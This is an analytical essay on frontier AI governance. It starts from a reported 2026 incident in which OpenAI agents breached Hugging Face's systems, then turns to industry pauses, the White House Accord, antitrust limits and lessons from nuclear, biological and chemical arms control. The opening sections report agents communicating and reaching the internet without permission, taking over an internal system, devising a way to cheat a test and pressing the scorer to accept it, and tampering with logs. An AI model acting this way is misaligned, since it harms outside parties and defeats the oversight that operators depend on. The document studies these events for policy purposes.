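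Nobody had told OpenAI's models to breach Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the breach, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

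| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
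| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore noticed the attack three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Its monitoring had worked at least in part, because the alert on June 27 led staff to the right test, but they let the test continue.

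The immediate clean-up fell to Hugging Face, which reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. The work was harder because the safeguards on commercial AI services could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that it could run on its own hardware, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets.

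OpenAI reported that the breach did not affect its products or its customers' data. The breach is thus a small, clear example of an externality, since OpenAI gained from the test and an outsider was harmed when the test failed. OpenAI could easily have paid for this damage, so its carelessness is not explained by the limit that bankruptcy places on a company's losses. A plausible explanation is that its staff did not expect a test to harm anyone outside the company.

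The breach also exposes a gap in policies that focus on release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a check before release would have come too late or not at all. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing companies has a similar weakness. They assume that a new capability creates risk only when it becomes visible to rivals, but the research model's capabilities caused harm while they were still secret.

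### What outsiders could find out

Within days, OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI then let in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

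*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. Some tried to tamper with logs. These findings make the episode look more like a failure to watch a large group of agents working together than like one model escaping by luck.

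The investigators also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That is useful, but OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident, and those dates began after it missed the warnings of May and June. Most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require an investigation after any serious enough incident. The commenter compared this to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. METR itself asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. It had already documented dozens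 of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so the need extends beyond OpenAI.

Disclosure can be slow when the victim does not raise the alarm first. A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on June 18. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened and at least ten days after learning of it. Hugging Face first heard from OpenAI on July 20, seven days after the attack ended. Both delays depended on when OpenAI noticed the incident and when it chose to disclose it.

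### The pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned such run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, which had reported escapes by its own agents, wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

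OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced this decision to the chatbot incident of September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

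By making these decisions, OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its competitors were free to continue. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company in a race can never stop alone.

But OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause. The agents had attacked its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. Their behavior was closer to an ordinary product defect than to a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. The pauses are much weaker evidence of what a company would do about a model that worked perfectly for its customers but also helped somebody build a weapon.

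The short pauses probably required little sacrifice, too. At the value Gan assigns to a head start, a two-week delay would reduce a 50 per cent chance of beating a rival to about 49 per cent. Shelving a finished model must have been a greater sacrifice, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how much greater.

The timing is a reason not to rely on such pauses. OpenAI kept testing after the warnings of May and June, and it resumed tests two days after finding a compromised internal system in July. It paused for longer only after an outside company had been harmed. OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and when it would be safe to start again, so a rival could not independently verify whether the pause was real or how long it would last.

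### Amodei's essay and the antitrust problem

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

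The replies produced a second promise to admit evaluators but no agreement on speed. Evaluators could still make later restraint easier by showing each company what the others are doing, and they could also inform the public.

Republican leaders were content to leave the matter to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but he rejected a moratorium because he thought the country would lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That position lets each company slow down on its own, but companies may break the law if they agree with competitors to slow down together.

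The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and they could treat a joint cap on AI training the same way. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

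This suspicion is reasonable because competitors who agree to slow down may be trying to avoid having to improve, even if the agreement also protects the public. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

Antitrust law generally allows companies to share safety research and write technical standards, and each may slow down because it sees the others doing so, provided they have not agreed to it. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves this way, but they need to see each other's progress. An evaluator who passed one company's training plans to another could create the kind of information exchange that antitrust officials distrust. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company had kept its public commitments.

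Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a possible model. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials would need to supervise any exempted AI agreement, because companies could otherwise use it to act as a cartel. Senator Thom Tillis suggested that the industry design its own rules and that Congress could write some of them into statute, with consequences for companies that broke them. His proposal might require an antitrust exemption.

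The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, is also investigating the companies over AI safety. An FTC official confirmed the industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on September 30. The same agency could also challenge an agreement among the companies to slow down.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI in general. The term in the accord's title does not mean AI far beyond human ability.

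The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
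- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The second layer addresses a weakness in the Hugging Face case, where an alert reached staff who did not stop the test. An outside auditor might also have asked why the agents could still reach each other after the first warnings. But the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to inform a victim, a government or the public, so a company could follow the accord and still take twelve weeks to tell a foreign government about an intrusion.

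The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model implies that without such a limit the companies still have the same reasons to race. The president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law either.

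In the accord, the companies agreed to meet to establish standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Shared standards could give a future law something definite to enforce, but the companies could also use them to argue that no law is needed.

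In early December, the companies were still developing more advanced models, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the AP that more powerful models were becoming harder to oversee. The breach had helped prompt bills in Congress, but lawmakers had not agreed on an approach. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, a deadline in early February 2027.

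## Control of atomic energy after 1945

The White House Accord leaves frontier AI with private companies and relies on them to police themselves. After the Second World War, by contrast, the United States government took sole ownership of atomic technology at home and offered to hand the most dangerous parts to an international body. The offer failed, and states later settled for much weaker controls. People who design rules for AI have borrowed from every stage of this history.

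### State monopoly, then licensed firms

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned the country's fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed it. Information about atomic weapons and power was secret, whoever had produced it, until the AEC chose to release it. Companies could work for the government under contract but could not develop atomic power commercially. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) call this a virtual government monopoly.

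The U.S. government had paid for the wartime Manhattan Project and already owned the plants, so it had little to confiscate. Secrecy delayed other countries less than many officials expected. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. One later war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped, and so had an official American primer on the bomb, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

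The United States had restricted atomic technology partly because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, but by 1954 that rivalry had become a reason to loosen the restrictions. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win prestige and allies by building power stations first. A second Atomic Energy Act therefore allowed companies to own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to load fuel and run it, so construction could start before the AEC had settled every safety question.

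The AEC now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties were incompatible within one agency, and that the AEC lost public trust by putting safety behind the other two. In 1956 it let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, although its own safety advisers had reservations. Some of that reactor's fuel melted ten years later, though nobody was hurt. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

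The AEC also had to decide how closely companies should guard fissile material. Its first draft rules, in early 1955, required detailed accounts and regular inventories. The commissioners thought this too burdensome, and Harold Price, who led the drafting, removed the requirements. He argued that the material was "more valuable than gold", so companies would protect it out of self-interest. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, worried that an enemy could still collect enough for a weapon, but Price's version passed. Strauss had the better argument, because a company that lost a few kilograms had to pay only their price, however much damage a thief could do with them. Similarly, the theft of model weights can harm the public far more than it harms their owner.

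### Who would pay for a nuclear accident

Utilities hesitated to build reactors, partly because they expected no quick profits and partly because a serious accident could bankrupt them. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that the damage might exceed the assets of any contractor or insurer, which is the judgment-proof problem from a company's point of view. Insurers had too little experience of reactors to calculate a premium, and a single claim might ruin them. By pooling their money, they could offer about $60 million of cover per plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. But a 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

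Congress filled part of the gap with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant's operator had to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million, and the government would pay up to another $500 million, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Together these sums would cover 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case. Operators owed nothing beyond that, and victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. AEC staff had wanted no ceiling because they saw no sound basis for choosing one. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

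The Act was originally a ten-year measure to help a new industry get started. Congress has kept renewing it, and the government's authority to provide cover now runs to the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society. Over time, though, most of the cost has moved from taxpayers to the operators:

| Year | Private insurance | Contributions from reactor operators | Federal government | Total |
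|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | Up to about $158 million per reactor | None below the ceiling | More than $16 billion |

Operators now pay these contributions after an accident at any plant, including one they don't own (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the total for 2025. This pool gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety, so it partly corrects the hazard externality that Gan describes among AI companies.

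Even $16 billion is small compared with the cost of a major disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. A similar pool for AI would raise far less because it would have very few members. Six frontier companies paying $158 million each would contribute less than $1 billion. Congress could set much higher contributions, but if it also capped the companies' liability, as it did for nuclear operators in 1957, it would weaken whatever caution the fear of bankruptcy still produces.

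### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946, while Congress was debating the first Act, the State Department prepared a plan to give up the American monopoly. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible, and consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. The plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power agency.

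The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. Much of the equipment used for nuclear power can also be used to make bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its staff intended. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could contribute to a bomb. No government would then have a lawful reason to run such a plant, so finding one would prove a breach. Countries could still operate power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", a treatment that scientists of the time wrongly believed could make it useless for weapons.

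The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have comparable plants on their own territory and could start to catch up. Enforcement would therefore depend on early warning and a balance of facilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts this cooperative approach with one based on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch opened his speech on June 14, 1946, with a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the report a good deal. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also left mining and refining to private industry.

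Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were widely understood as a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

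Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, but the issue probably mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war over it, whatever the voting rules were.

### Why the order of steps was so hard

The two sides could not agree who should give up an advantage first. The United States had bombs and the factories to make more, and the Soviet Union had kept secret how much uranium it had and how far its research had got. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and let the Americans keep their bombs until late in the process. If Washington abandoned the plan halfway, it would have given up very little and learned where the Soviet sites were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Several American generals favoured a preventive war in these years, so Moscow had good reason to fear that the survey would be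 used to choose targets.

Gromyko's proposed sequence put the United States at risk. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, inspectors would not have had time to search a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin could have kept developing a bomb in secret until he had the world's only atomic weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes solve this kind of problem by dividing an exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. That is difficult when one side's advantage is information. Once inspectors had found the Soviet plants, Moscow could not make their locations secret again if the Americans later broke the deal. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have reassured the Americans without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

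Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. By late August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. American officials had largely given up by mid-1946, and both governments kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. The episode shows how mistrust can make any order of steps unacceptable, but it leaves open whether two governments that really wanted a deal would have reached one.

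Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that more equal military power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to identify. AI may be more promising in this respect, since American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

### Inspectors without ownership

The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. It owns no mines and runs no power stations. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the IAEA as much weaker than the central authority Baruch had proposed.

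The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the IAEA a much larger job. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty avoided the dispute over who should disarm first, which had defeated the Baruch Plan, by letting the five keep their weapons.

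That bargain was unequal, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. American security guarantees to allies helped limit the spread. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Finke adds that governments accepted unusually intrusive inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger.

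The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like a financial audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 108, they need to know whether the missing 2 kilograms are stuck in the pipes, reflect a measurement error or have left the plant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

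This method works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

Accounting fails completely if a country never declares the material. Iraq was a member of the treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no right to visit routinely.

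In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that countries may choose to accept. Those that do must declare more of their activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared material. These powers address the weakness Iraq had exploited, but they came 40 years after the agency was founded and only after a war had exposed the problem.

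The IAEA cannot punish countries itself and reports serious breaches to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

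### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives reasons to focus on them: large training runs need detectable physical infrastructure, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and regulators can measure the amount of computation. A few companies make the most advanced chips, though Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

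Plutonium ends up inside the bomb, but chips stay in the data centre and can do lawful work the next day. An inspector who counted every chip would therefore know how much training a country could do but not what it had trained. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat, but it is much harder to tell what they are used for. Ansari points out that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. They would face the problem nuclear inspectors had at Tuwaitha, where permitted and forbidden work took place at the same site. They would also have less time. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months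 to build. Verification methods designed for AI might reduce these problems, but inspectors cannot simply copy nuclear accounting.

Copying is also where the comparison is weakest. An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows no loss. Controls on chips do little to stop someone from running a stolen model if running it takes far less computing power than training it did. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, acknowledge that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

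Private ownership makes AI harder to control mainly because frontier companies already own what they need. The number of owners matters less, since American regulators supervised 63 privately run power reactors in the late 1970s, far more than there are frontier companies today. Those regulators' power came partly from control of the fuel, which the government owned until the 1960s and which operators still needed a licence to possess after that. A government that wanted the position the Atomic Energy Commission held in 1946 would have to take the AI companies' assets from their shareholders, as would any "Manhattan Project" for AI.

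Atomic power had so little commercial value in its early years that the government had to offer utilities free research and free use of fuel to interest them. The strict controls of 1946 therefore cost the economy very little. AI already earns its developers a great deal of money, and any strict limit would have immediate costs for them and their customers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers countries civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint, but that technology can help them build weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A country that received a frontier model's weights in return for restraint would need much less work than India did to put them to military use, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes.

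There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of the atomic bomb. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb could do, while AI has caused no comparable disaster. But even that evidence did not produce an agreement to control the bomb. Stalin apparently had little fear of the bomb or of an arms race, and many American officials believed they could stay ahead. Fear of losing control of AI could turn the race into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but only if rival governments share that fear.

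Zaidi and Dafoe identify another obstacle to limiting AI. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little, so it can risk discussing limits. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. But they also thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946. Their judgement about interests looks less secure after several years of American restrictions on chip sales to China.

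### Defenders and critics of the analogy

Hatz examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early attempts at control, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The critics Hatz cites mostly object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Klyman and Piliero, among others, stress that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies lead its development. Stewart argues that digital technology is much harder to detect. Critics particularly object to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because software changes faster than an international agency can respond and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

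Baker makes a narrower comparison. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements if governments focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further. They revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and also propose an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty that would limit access to advanced AI, set rules for its use and give other countries a share of the benefits.

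Hatz sides with those who defend comparing AI to nuclear technology, but does not claim that the two are closely alike. Researchers can still use the comparison to find useful concepts, learn which policies failed and make radical proposals easier to discuss. The lessons from failed policies seem the most valuable. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept an agreement that preserves one country's lead. Past radical proposals are less persuasive support for new ones, because the boldest nuclear plan was never tried.

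The review's selection criteria also favour its conclusion. Hatz included only works that engaged with the nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, so writers who rejected the comparison outright were less likely to be included. The 43 works are good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but much weaker evidence that it leads to better policy.

Hatz found that researchers who study domestic safety regulation were the most optimistic. Some want AI developers to prove that their systems stay below agreed levels of risk, as nuclear operators must. The early AEC could not apply such a standard with much precision. In 1956 the head of its safety advisers told Congress that deciding whether a reactor's hazard was low enough remained "a matter of competent judgment". AI regulators would start from a similar position, and companies would already be operating the systems that the regulators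 had to judge.

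## The biological and chemical weapons treaties, without and with inspectors

Atomic power had almost no market when the United States took control of it in 1946. When governments tried to ban biological and chemical weapons, private companies were already using much the same ingredients and equipment to make vaccines, beer, dyes and plastics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 left those companies alone and has no inspectors, whereas inspectors visit private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

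### A ban that nobody could check

Members of the biological treaty may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers agents that nobody had invented in 1972 and still lets drug companies grow dangerous microbes. But it also means an outsider has to judge what a laboratory intends. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) explains, for example, that a manufacturer making a vaccine against botulinum toxin produces a large quantity of the toxin and makes it harmless only late in the process.

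A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation. The council had never ordered one when Tucker wrote, and it turned down a Russian request in 2022. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. From about 1974 Biopreparat, officially a maker of medical products, ran a network of institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme, which also included separate military sites, employed tens of thousands of people. A speaker at a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing called it a violation "on an almost unimaginable scale". Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that his colleagues had never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that America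 was ending its own programme. Without inspectors, the Americans had no good way to prove that they had ended it.

In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the plant but could not inspect it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Researchers then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

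### How inspectors got into chemical plants

The chemical treaty also bans weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, and amounts above which a plant comes under the rules. Brown (2021), an official at the U.S. Commerce Department, sets out most of these amounts in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*:

| Group | Typical example | Amount that brings a plant under the rules |
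|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons, and ingredients with almost no other use | Sarin | Very small amounts; a country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes |
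| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes |

A company declares its production to its own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of plants at a few days' notice or less. They compare the records with the equipment and can take samples to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

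The system started slowly. The Acronym Institute found in an early review that inspections cost less than expected, but nearly a quarter of the members had not sent in their declarations. The United States had not yet declared its chemical industry.

Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No country has ever made such a demand. A government that did might have to reveal how it had learned about the site, could expect a demand in return, and would look foolish if the evidence had gone by the time inspectors arrived. The power may have deterred some cheating, but the threat is probably weak because nobody has carried it out in almost 30 years.

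American chemical companies had good commercial reasons to support the treaty. It restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the industry's trade association warned that American firms could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify it. The companies also didn't want the public to associate their products with poison gas, after Iraq had made weapons in the 1980s with ingredients from Western suppliers. They helped design the treaty's inspections, and the Washington think tank CSIS called them a "valuable partner" in that work.

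Because they helped with the drafting, the companies could also press for limits on what inspectors saw, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*. An inspector can often confirm that a plant makes pesticide without learning which catalyst or temperature makes the process profitable.

### What the chemical inspectors achieved

Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes in all. They destroyed everything they had declared while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline.

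The treaty has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Member states added Novichoks to the treaty's Schedule 1 list only in 2020, although its general ban already covered them. Any list of dangerous AI capabilities would also need a general rule to supplement it, because developers will produce capabilities that the people who wrote the list did not foresee.

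Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 the Syrian air force used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW came to suspect that more than 100 sites had been involved in the programme, several times as many as he had declared.

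The OPCW had detected the breach years earlier. Enforcement failed because it again depended on the Security Council, where the Syrian civilians at risk had no say.

### The biological protocol of 2001

In 1995, members of the biological treaty began negotiating a protocol, modeled on the chemical treaty, that would add declarations, visits and challenge investigations. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), the aim was to make any government considering cheating less certain that it could hide the work. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the draft even with changes.

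The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) argued that the inspection model used for chemical weapons did not suit biological ones. A limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because those ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can list all of these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious. In the United States alone, thousands or even tens of thousands of sites could do work relevant to biological weapons, and the list changed constantly. Under the protocol, inspectors would have visited a small sample of a nearly arbitrary selection of sites, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

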